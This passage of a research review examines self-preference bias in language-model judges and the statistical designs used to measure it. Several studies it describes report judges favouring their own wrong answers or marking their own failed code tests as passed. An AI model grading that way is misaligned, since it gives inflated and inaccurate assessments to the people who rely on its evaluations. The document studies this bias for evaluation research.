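A judge could also recognise its own answer from the content, such as the option it picks or the passage it cites. Recognition from content and simple agreement predict the same verdict here, because the judge's own answer always picks the option the judge rates as correct. To separate them, a researcher could pair the correct answer with a third model's answer that picks the same wrong option as the judge. A judge that merely agrees with the option should choose the third model's answer about as often as its own. It should choose that answer less often if it favours answers it attributes to itself and can tell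 that another model wrote the reasoning.

Paraphrasing may also leave a style of its own. A model may write differently when restating someone else's argument than when answering a question, so the judge may have seen one answer in the model's normal style and one in its paraphrasing style. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, gives some reason to think that judges can notice traces of rewriting. The researchers had models edit parts of one another's stories, 36,000 in all, and asked the model that wrote each story to find the edited part. Six frontier models did so more often than chance, though their success depended heavily on which model had done the editing. However, an edited passage next to untouched text is easier to spot than a completely rewritten answer.

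Finally, the paraphrase may have made the rival's answer worse. The judge was restating an argument for an option it had rejected, and could have weakened or distorted the argument without a noticeable change in style. The human comparison used synonym replacement, which changes two words, so it can't rule this out for paraphrases. Unrelated judges could test for it by comparing the rival's answer before and after the paraphrase.

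Mahbub and Feng tried to separate the effect of style from that of belief by swapping the reasons. The judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, which their own reason supported. The weaker judges favoured their original wrong option more strongly when the rival argued for it. The researchers interpret the first result as favouritism towards the judge's own writing, strong enough to outweigh its beliefs. But strong models generally write better explanations than weak ones, so both groups could simply have followed the better explanation, which usually comes from the stronger model. Repeating the test with models of equal ability would reduce this problem.

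If the bias comes mainly from the judge agreeing with the answer's claims, a rewrite that preserves those claims cannot remove it, because a judge that accepts a false claim will reward it in any style. Mahbub and Feng accept this and argue that the realistic aim is to keep a judge from relying too heavily on its existing beliefs.

### Measuring bias against a panel of other judges

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so in *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a stand-in for true quality. They call these verdicts gold judgments. The judges under test came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

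Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. In their model,

DBG = average of [σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*)]

where *δ* is how much better the judge's own answer really is, *b* is the extra credit the judge gives it, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning. If the two answers are equally good and *b* is 0.4, the judge's own answer wins 60% of the time instead of 50%, and the DBG score is 10 points. If the judge's answer is much better, with *δ* at 2, the same *b* raises its chance of winning only from 88% to 92%. The score therefore depends on how close the answers are as well as on the judge's bias.

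Chen and colleagues calculate a model's DBG score by subtracting the panel's win rate for the model from the win rate the model gives itself. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% and the panel gave it 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2, meaning it underrated itself relative to the panel. Comparing Qwen's rating only with Llama's, which gave Qwen 50.0%, would have suggested slight self-preference.

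The panel is reasonably reliable for judging average quality but less so for judging single answers. In a check on 100 questions with three pairs of models, its win rates came within three points of human annotators' win rates, but the two agreed on only 74% of the individual comparisons. If all three panel members share a preference that the annotators don't, it will affect the DBG score as if it were a difference in quality.

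A judge that guesses can also get a high DBG score. If its answers should win 10% of the time, guessing will make them win 50%, giving a score of 40 points even though the judge has no bias toward its own answers. This may explain some of the small models' very high scores, such as 41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, whereas Mahbub and Feng found that larger models had more serious harmful self-preference. Guessing could account for much of this disagreement, because when a judge's own answer is wrong, guessing still picks the correct one half the time. The judge then appears less biased than one that confidently prefers its own wrong answer.

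Reasoning before answering did not remove the preference. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, had DBG scores of 4.8 and 0.6, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

### Rewriting both answers into one style

To test the effect of style, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair, first in an "attractive" style and then in a humorous one. They removed DeepSeek from the panel for this test, so that it would not judge its own rewriting. Each pair consisted of a large and a small model from one family, and each model judged the pair. Subtracting the panel's win rates from the judges' own gives these DBG scores, in percentage points:

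| Judge | Original | Attractive | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.3 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The average fell from 6.5 to 3.7 in the attractive style and to 3.0 in the humorous one. But two of the large Qwen judges' scores rose in the attractive style. With 500 questions per pair, a change of a point or two could be due to chance.

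The largest fall in DBG score, for Llama-3.1-8B, is misleading because this judge's verdicts hardly changed. It gave its own answers 49.5% of wins before the rewriting, 49.8% in the attractive style and 48.6% in the humorous style. Its score fell because the panel's win rate for its answers rose from 30.8% to 42.6% in the attractive style and 41.2% in the humorous style. A judge that guessed every time would produce the same pattern. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average score still falls, from 4.7 to 3.2 and 2.3, which is some sign that style matters, but the effect is much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B's fall suggests.

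Chen and colleagues don't report whether rewriting the answers made them harder for the judges to recognise. The rewriting probably left many clues, as paraphrasing did in Sun and colleagues' tests.

Self-preference rose across the board after Mahbub and Feng's paraphrases, but not here. The editing may explain the difference, because here a third model rewrote both answers, so any damage or added style affected both. The questions also differ. Two answers to an open-ended question can both be good, so a judge's beliefs have less influence than when one option is right and the other wrong.

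### Training two models on the same data

Another way to make two models' answers alike is to train the models on the same examples. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the UltraChat conversation dataset. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The developers' own instruction-trained versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen, so extra training alone does not explain the fall.

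Shared data changes both how a model judges and how it writes, so this experiment can't show which change reduced the preference. Sharing data is also impractical as a remedy for someone grading finished commercial models.

Chen and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token as it processes a text. Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version each gave their own answers more attention than the other model gave them. Both models gave more attention to the instruction-trained version's answers, which were generally better. The researchers suggest that extra attention contributes to self-preference. They did not test whether changing the attention would change the verdicts, so the extra attention may equally be a by-product of reading familiar or well-written text.

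### When style is part of the quality

Rewriting an answer can remove some of its merit along with the clues about which model wrote it. A numbered list makes an eight-step repair easier to follow, and a model that writes one deserves credit. If an evaluator removes the numbering and the judge then prefers another model's answer, the evaluator has discarded a real advantage. Adjusting the scores statistically for length and formatting carries the same risk.

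The panel's verdicts in the study by Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened. Before the rewriting, the panel preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to its 8B version 68.9% of the time. This fell to 57.5% when the answers were rewritten in the attractive style and 54.9% in the humorous style. The study tested four pairs of models in both styles, and the win rate moved closer to 50% in seven of the eight combinations. The panel may have been overrating the larger models' style, but DeepSeek may also have clarified the smaller models' explanations while rewriting them.

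To check that rewriting had preserved the content, the researchers converted one model's original and rewritten answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and plotted them. The two sets overlapped heavily, which rules out a complete change of subject. But an embedding can stay almost the same when a rewrite clarifies a muddled explanation or drops a crucial "not".

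Human graders could help decide between the two explanations by comparing the two models' answers before and after rewriting. If their preference for the larger model shrank as much as the panel's did, the rewriting probably removed merit. If it did not shrink, the panel was probably rewarding style. People respond to style too, so the test would be most convincing on tasks where they have to use the answer, such as carrying out a repair it describes.

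## Comparisons of many judges scoring the same answers

Rewriting an answer can change its quality along with its style, so a researcher can instead keep the answer and prompt fixed and change the judge. If a model ranks its own answer higher than other judges do, a difference in quality can't explain the gap, because they all judged the same answer. The judges may still differ in other ways, such as generosity, so the design has to account for those too.

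### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers every question and every model judges all the answers. The average scores form a square table, as in this invented example with three models:

| Judge | X's answers | Y's answers | Z's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Y | 9.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Z | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The answers by X, Y and Z deserve 8, 6 and 5 points. Judge Y adds a point to every answer, judge Z subtracts one from every answer, and each judge adds half a point to its own answers.

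Simple comparisons hide the half point that each judge adds to its own answers. Judge X scores its own answers 3 points above the average of the other models' answers, mostly because its answers are better. Judge Y scores its own answers 2 points higher than the other judges do, mostly because it is lenient. Judge Z scores its own answers 1 point lower than the other judges do, so it seems biased against itself, although it adds the same half point as X and Y.

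A two-way model separates these influences:

score = *b* + author effect + judge effect + *g* × own + error

Here *b* is the overall level, the author effect is how well a model's answers score across all judges, and the judge effect is how generously a judge scores all authors. "Own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so *g* is the extra favour judges show their own answers. Chae and colleagues used a statistical model of this kind to analyse their blind story-idea experiment.

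In a complete table, *g* is the average of the diagonal cells, where models judge themselves, minus the average of the other cells. Each author and each judge appears once on the diagonal and twice elsewhere, so quality and generosity contribute equally to both averages and cancel. In the example, 6.83 − 6.33 recovers the half point.

A value of *g* above zero could be due to chance. To check, a researcher keeps the scores but swaps the judges' labels, for example by counting judge Y's row as X's, and recalculates *g*. Three judges allow six labellings, including the true one. The true labelling gives 0.5 and the other five give 0 or −0.25. But even if authorship made no difference, the true labelling would give the highest *g* one time in six, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. With five models there are 120 labellings, and the p-value can go as low as 0.008.

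### Answer Rank Bias

Ansari and colleagues used ranks instead of scores. For each answer, they calculated

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the author's own judge

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did on average. Suppose the seven outside judges rank an answer by GPT-5.6 Sol 5th, 4th, 6th, 5th, 3rd, 7th and 5th, which averages 5. If Sol ranks it 2nd, the Answer Rank Bias is 3 positions. A single gap could be ordinary disagreement, so the researchers averaged over hundreds of questions.

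Using ranks removes differences in generosity between judges, because every judge assigns each rank exactly once. When every model both writes and judges, the average Answer Rank Bias equals the *g* of the two-way model calculated from ranks, with the sign reversed, so the two estimators measure the same thing on different scales.

Using ranks inflates the measured bias. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, another answer moves down one, so each model's answers rank lower with the outside judges when those judges promote their own. If each of eight judges promotes its own answer by *d* places, the average Answer Rank Bias is *d* + *d*/7, which overstates the promotion by a seventh.

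### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

The medical study, dated September 2026, used 620 questions, covering 30 specialties, that practising US doctors had submitted through the OpenEvidence platform. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question in the role of the relevant specialist. The judges, who were told not to guess who had written the unlabelled answers, produced 4,960 rankings.

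The average bias of 1.22 positions, out of a possible seven, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. Allowing for the side effect of ranking, each judge promoted its own answer by about 1.07 places. The study's other two measures give a different picture:

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-answer win rate | Average rank of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
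| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

Answer Score Bias is the score a judge gives its own answer minus the average score from the outside judges, on a scale from 0 to 5. The own-answer win rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The last column averages the ranks from all eight judges.

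Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. This can happen when a harsh judge marks every answer down but marks its own down less. A judge's general severity affects its Answer Score Bias, and the quality of the answers affects its win rate, so neither measures self-favour alone. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, scored its own answers generously but still ranked them near the bottom because they were much weaker than most of the others.

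Answer Rank Bias removes both problems, but the outside judges' rankings limit how high it can go. Opus's win rate of 99.4% means it ranked its own answers about 1.04 on average, while the outside judges ranked them about 2.01. Even if Opus had ranked itself first every time, its Answer Rank Bias would have been only 1.01. Its actual figure of 0.97 is close to that maximum, so it doesn't show that Opus is a fairer judge than Sol.

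Bias depended much less on the medical specialty than on the judge. Average bias ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and the researchers found no clear evidence that specialty made a difference. Longer answers ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length. But models favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the bias.

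The same eight models also played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. Judges ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns, and the bias stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, with no clear trend. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight, and its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Most of that drop came from the quality of its consultations rather than the loss of a strong bias, because its Answer Rank Bias only fell from 0.62 to 0.41.

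Showing the authors' names on 200 of the clinical questions reduced the bias only slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The drop is probably not due to chance (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.15 to −0.04).

The names may still have influenced the rankings. If the name "Claude Opus 5" raised an answer's rank with every judge, the two parts of Answer Rank Bias would change together and the result would stay the same. The measure detects only a judge's extra response to its own name, which the judge may not recognise if its developer chose the name after collecting the training data.

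The study appeared before physicians had finished their blinded review of the answers, and a judge that disagrees with the panel can still be right. If the physicians also ranked Sol's answers well above where the outside judges did, part of Sol's 2.94-position difference from those judges would reflect good judgment. Each model wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked each list once, so the study can't show how much the results would vary if repeated.

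### Favour without recognition

A positive result in a crossed design doesn't show how the author's identity affected the grade, or whether the judge had any information about who wrote the answer. In the blind medical rankings, that information could come only from the text, but a judge reading its own text may recognise its style, find the wording familiar, or agree with the claims.

A model may also favour its own answers because it applies the same standards when it judges as when it writes. For example, a model that has learned to treat exact doses as a mark of a good clinical answer will include them in its own answers and rank any answer that has them highly, without identifying who wrote it. The scores would look the same if the model recognised its own answers and rewarded them for being its own. Ansari and colleagues therefore describe their result as an affinity for a model's own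 output, not as recognition. Hiding the author's style would do little to remove a preference that comes from shared standards.

### Descriptions of products, papers and films

A similar design produced a very different result with older models. Laurito and colleagues found that five models strongly preferred model-written descriptions of products, papers and films to human-written ones. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues called this "AI-AI bias".

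The same five models had written the descriptions, so the results form a square table for each kind of material. Żatuchin used these tables to ask whether each model liked its own text more than the author and judge effects would predict. The own-model term *g* is a difference in the share of choices, so 0.01 is one percentage point:

| Material | Own-model term | 95% interval | p-value from relabelling |
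|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.74 |
| Films | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.07 |
| All three | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.14 |

None of these differs clearly from zero. Across the 15 combinations of author and material, the author's own model was the most favourable judge of its text in 4, compared with 3 expected by chance. A true own-model term as large as 0.05 would have produced a significant pooled result 97% of the time, but the data provide little evidence about effects below about 0.03.

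Many of the individual choices share a judge, an author and a prompt, so they are not independent. Żatuchin fitted a regression that treated these thousands of choices as independent, and the pooled own-model term appeared highly significant, which would have led to the opposite conclusion. Relabelling whole judges avoids this mistake. The averages in the tables varied about four times as much as random variation between single choices would produce. Part of this variation came from GPT-3.5, whose share for GPT-4's film summaries went from 0.54 to 0.66 to 0.70 in three runs of the same test as its number of invalid replies rose.

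The same caution applies to the medical study's narrow confidence interval, which reflects the variation between 620 questions and doesn't indicate how a different set of eight models would behave.

Żatuchin's declared commercial interest applies to this result too, but the counts he used are public, so others can repeat the calculation. His result doesn't contradict the medical one, because the tests differed. All his judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the texts were short descriptions. More importantly, his judges always compared a model's text with a person's, never with another model's. A judge that prefers model-written text in general will choose both its own and other models' descriptions nearly every time, so any extra preference for its own is hard to detect. The medical judges ranked their own answers against those of seven other models.

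In data that Tan and colleagues published in 2024, four models answered questions using two background passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The same test gave a large own-model term on these data, +0.148, with a p-value of 0.042, the lowest possible with four models. But Żatuchin points out that a model's preference for its own passage can't be separated from agreement with the content, because a passage that a model writes usually repeats claims the model would make anyway.

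### Correct and incorrect votes for oneself

When questions have a known answer, researchers can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* did this with 11 judges on maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, so differences between judges can't come from different opponents. The measures below use only questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

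On the maths problems, about 97% of the votes that Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen judge, cast for its own answers were justified. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one on 96 of 100 questions, and it votes for itself on all 96 and on 3 of the other 4. Then 96 of its 99 votes for itself, or 97%, are justified. If it voted for itself every time without reading the answers, 96% of those votes would still be justified. A high share of justified votes therefore mainly shows that the model often answers correctly.

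The 86% is more informative about judging, but it doesn't separate self-preference from difficulty with the question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a stricter test with a baseline that does. The researchers took a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for that one. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference.

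On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, which isn't directly comparable with the 86% because that figure counted final verdicts. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, leaving 20 points of self-preference. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6% and other models' about 36%, so it favoured its own mistakes slightly less than other models' mistakes, although it had looked biased before the correction.

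*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated four earlier studies in this way, including the one that introduced the DBG score, and reported results for 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The body of the paper, the abstract and the conference page each describe its most prominent figure, 89.6%, differently. According to the body, judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The abstract reads as if the results that remain significant account for 89.6% of measured self-preference. According to a summary for general readers on the conference page, 89.6% of reported instances lack the signature of real self-preference.

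The detailed results support the version in the body of the paper. The average percentage fall is 89.6% across 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding four that involve news summaries. The general summary can't be right, because self-preference remained significant in 28 of the 54 combinations (52%), close to the 51% in the abstract.

Even the average fall somewhat overstates the effect of the correction. It is pulled up by judges that turned out to favour other models' wrong answers, for which the fall was more than 100%. Counting those cases as 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Among the 28 combinations that remained significant, the average fall was about 75%. The uncorrected figure is also too high, because it counts every vote for a judge's own wrong answer as self-preference, even when the judge was guessing.

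The remaining bias is large enough to matter. On the knowledge questions, all five Qwen judges still favoured their own wrong answers, by 3 to 19 points, and Llama 3.3 70B did so by 23 points. On the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng used for synonym replacement, only one of three judges, Llama-4-Scout, still had a positive bias, of 6.5 points. Panickssery and colleagues had found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, among other models, favoured their own news summaries. In this comparison, both favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own inferior ones, by 18 to 23 points, but this result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

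A judge might still prefer its own wrong answer because it believes the mistake. The researchers checked this by using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Agreement with the stated answer therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining preference. The judge may also have found its own reasoning more convincing or more familiar.

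The correction also weakens the case for one proposed remedy, having judges reason step by step before the verdict. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, judges that did this chose their own wrong answers less often. With the baseline in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning may have made the judges more accurate in general without reducing their bias toward their own answers.

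### Human scores as the reference

A panel of LLM judges may share preferences that people don't have. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore used human scores as the measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored every answer on six criteria, such as completeness and conciseness. The nine models then scored the same answers. Leaving out a term for the criterion, the regression was

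judge's score = *b* + judge effect + *s* × human score + *g* × own + *f* × family + error

where *s* is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones, and *f* captures favour for other models of the same family. Each judge has its own *s* and *g*. If *s* is 0.8, *g* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, two answers that people score at 0.5 will get 0.65 when the judge wrote them and 0.40 when another model did.

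The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted.

Noise in the human scores could produce part of this pattern. The annotators' agreement was low by one standard measure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If noisy scores understate how much better a strong model's answers are, the estimate of *g* will include some of the missing quality. Strong models will then seem to favour themselves, and weak ones to mark themselves down. The estimates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B are consistent with this explanation, but GPT-3.5, a weaker model, has a positive estimate. Adding an author effect, as in the two-way model, would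 account for any quality that affected the judges' scores but not the annotators'.

### Judges that favour other models

The average own-model term can also be near zero because some judges favour their own answers and others penalise them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found such a split among 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 questions. The researchers then paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale, showed each pair to a judge in both orders, and counted how often the judge chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had the judge compare pairs of similar answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

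Eight judges chose their own answers more often than the baseline, nine less often, and three at close to the baseline rate. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. The confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero by a wide margin.

A result near zero doesn't always mean a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline. It almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so its verdicts depended on position and couldn't show whether it preferred its own answers.

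Subtracting the baseline can't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a judge with consistent preferences will choose the target about half the time, whatever style it prefers. The baseline therefore corrects for verdicts that depend on position, but a judge's preference for its own style remains in the result. Judges may like LongCat's answers more, and Claude's less, than the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini suggest.

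The other 19 judges could help settle this, because their baseline pairs include answers by LongCat and Claude. If they also chose LongCat's answers far more than half the time, LongCat's high figure would mostly be an author effect. If they chose them about half the time, the preference would be specific to LongCat as a judge.

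## Studies of familiar wording, shared training data and model families

A judge can prefer its own answers, or those of a related model, without identifying which model wrote them. The wording may be familiar to it, or the model that wrote the answer may have been trained on the judge's output. The judge may also miss errors in an answer because it makes the same ones. Researchers study these explanations by measuring how similar an answer or its author is to the judge, then checking whether grades rise with that similarity.

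### Perplexity and the explanation from 2024

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer of *N* tokens to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

Suppose a judge reads two equally good four-token answers that make the same point. It gives the tokens of the first answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.8. Each token of the second answer is half as likely as the matching token in the first, which doubles the perplexity to 5.7. A judge that favours familiar text would choose the first answer.

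In 2024, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested for this tendency on Chatbot Arena data, in which people had compared pairs of answers. It first measured how often eight judges agreed with the human votes. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-percentage-point gap was the largest among the eight judges.

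The gap probably overstates GPT-4's favouritism, because people preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, and some of the few votes against it were probably slips or matters of taste. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 gave only the list. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

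The researchers tested the effect of familiarity by grouping pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and comparing the judges' choices with people's in each group. People also tend to prefer some low-perplexity answers, for instance because they are more fluent, so a judge's preference suggests bias only if it is stronger than theirs. Four of six older open models showed this stronger preference, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later. For four of the older models, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. The researchers concluded that judges overrate familiar text whoever wrote it, and favour their own answers because those are familiar.

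The study left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at this stage because their perplexities were unavailable, so it did not test the explanation on the judge with the largest gap. One of the older models, oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit the explanation. It favoured familiar text more than people did, and its own answers were more familiar to it than other models' answers, yet it slightly underrated its own. Familiarity may raise a grade without being the main reason a judge favours itself.

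### Four families judging one another

The same explanation should apply to related models, since their wording is likely to be familiar to the judge too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. When a verdict changed with the order, each answer received half a win.

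The researchers held the answers' family fixed and compared the judges:

| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average win rate from the other three judges | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have made Qwen seem strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi seem unbiased, with a gap of −0.4. Those gaps mostly reflect quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

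The lifts average 6.7 points, but a judge's favouritism towards its own family accounts for only about 5 of them. The rest arises because the judges that provide the baseline also favour their own families, and each win they give those families is a loss for another, which lowers the baseline a little. Order-dependent verdicts reduce the average lift, because they made up 55.4% of the pairs and added nothing to it. The preference may therefore be stronger where a judge's verdicts are stable.

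Awuni and colleagues say that no judge scored its own output. The main run used each family's larger model as the judge, and a second run used the smaller models to judge the same answers. If all the answers came from these eight models, the judges in one of the runs must have scored some of their own. The average lift was almost the same in both runs (6.7 and 6.6 points), but part of it could be self-preference.

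Differences in quality don't seem to explain the lift. Two people compared a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and accounting for the verdicts they agreed on did not reduce the family effect. But they agreed on only 66.5% of the sample, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

The researchers then measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others. These are perplexities of about 2 and 4, so the wording of answers from the judge's own family was much more predictable to it.

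Adding this measure to a regression that already accounted for quality, style and length reduced the family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116. An answer from the judge's model family had about 35% higher odds of winning before the adjustment and about 12% higher odds after it. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

The 61% fall in the coefficient does not mean that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a researcher adds a variable, even one that isn't part of the cause. Familiar text may also have qualities that the judge values for other reasons. The measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer, so it would have missed later differences. To show that familiarity itself raises the grade, researchers would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

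### Self-preference within bands of length, familiarity and recognition

Another way to test an explanation is to compare answers that don't differ in the proposed cause. If judges favour their own answers only because those answers are familiar, the preference should disappear when other models' answers are equally familiar. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran this test with 12 judges that marked individual requirements as met or unmet.

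A program can check the requirements in two of their three benchmarks. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. The third, HealthBench, contains medical conversations and requirements written by people, and the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as its answer key.

Their measure counts only requirements that an answer fails:

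ratio = share of its own failures that a judge marks as met ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as met

GPT-5 failed 337 tests on LiveCodeBench. When it judged its own answers, it marked 128 of those tests (38.0%) as passed. For unrelated models, it marked an average of only 1.9% of failed tests as passed, so the ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference.

That ratio partly reflects GPT-5's ability, because a strong model's mistakes are subtler and harder to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one model at a time on tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each estimate comes from little more than 200 tests, but they suggest a large bias. In other cases the ratio was close to or below 1. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71 on HealthBench, which means it caught its own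 failures more often than those of unrelated models.

The researchers then recalculated the ratio for different groups of answers:

| Judges' own answers | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 5.32 | 1.10 |
| Lowest-perplexity band | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Judge says it wrote them | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| Judge says it did not | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

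The perplexity row compares a judge's own answers with equally familiar answers by other models. The higher-perplexity bands contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable ratios. If familiarity explained everything, the ratio would be 1, but it remained clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench, which counts against the 2024 explanation. Familiarity may still be part of the cause, because the ratios within the lowest band are smaller than the nine judges' averages without grouping by perplexity, which were about 1.8 on LiveCodeBench and 1.1 on IFEval. The uncertainty on LiveCodeBench is wide, however.

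The clearest difference was between answers that judges claimed as their own and those they disowned. On LiveCodeBench, judges wrongly marked failed tests as passed 1.88 times as often in answers they claimed as their own as in unrelated models' answers, but only 0.72 times as often in answers of their own that they disowned. However, self-recognition tests have shown that models tend to claim answers they like, so a judge that wrongly believes a program works may both pass its failed tests and claim the program. The figures also combine nine judges, so part of the gap may come from differences between judges that often claim answers and those that rarely do.

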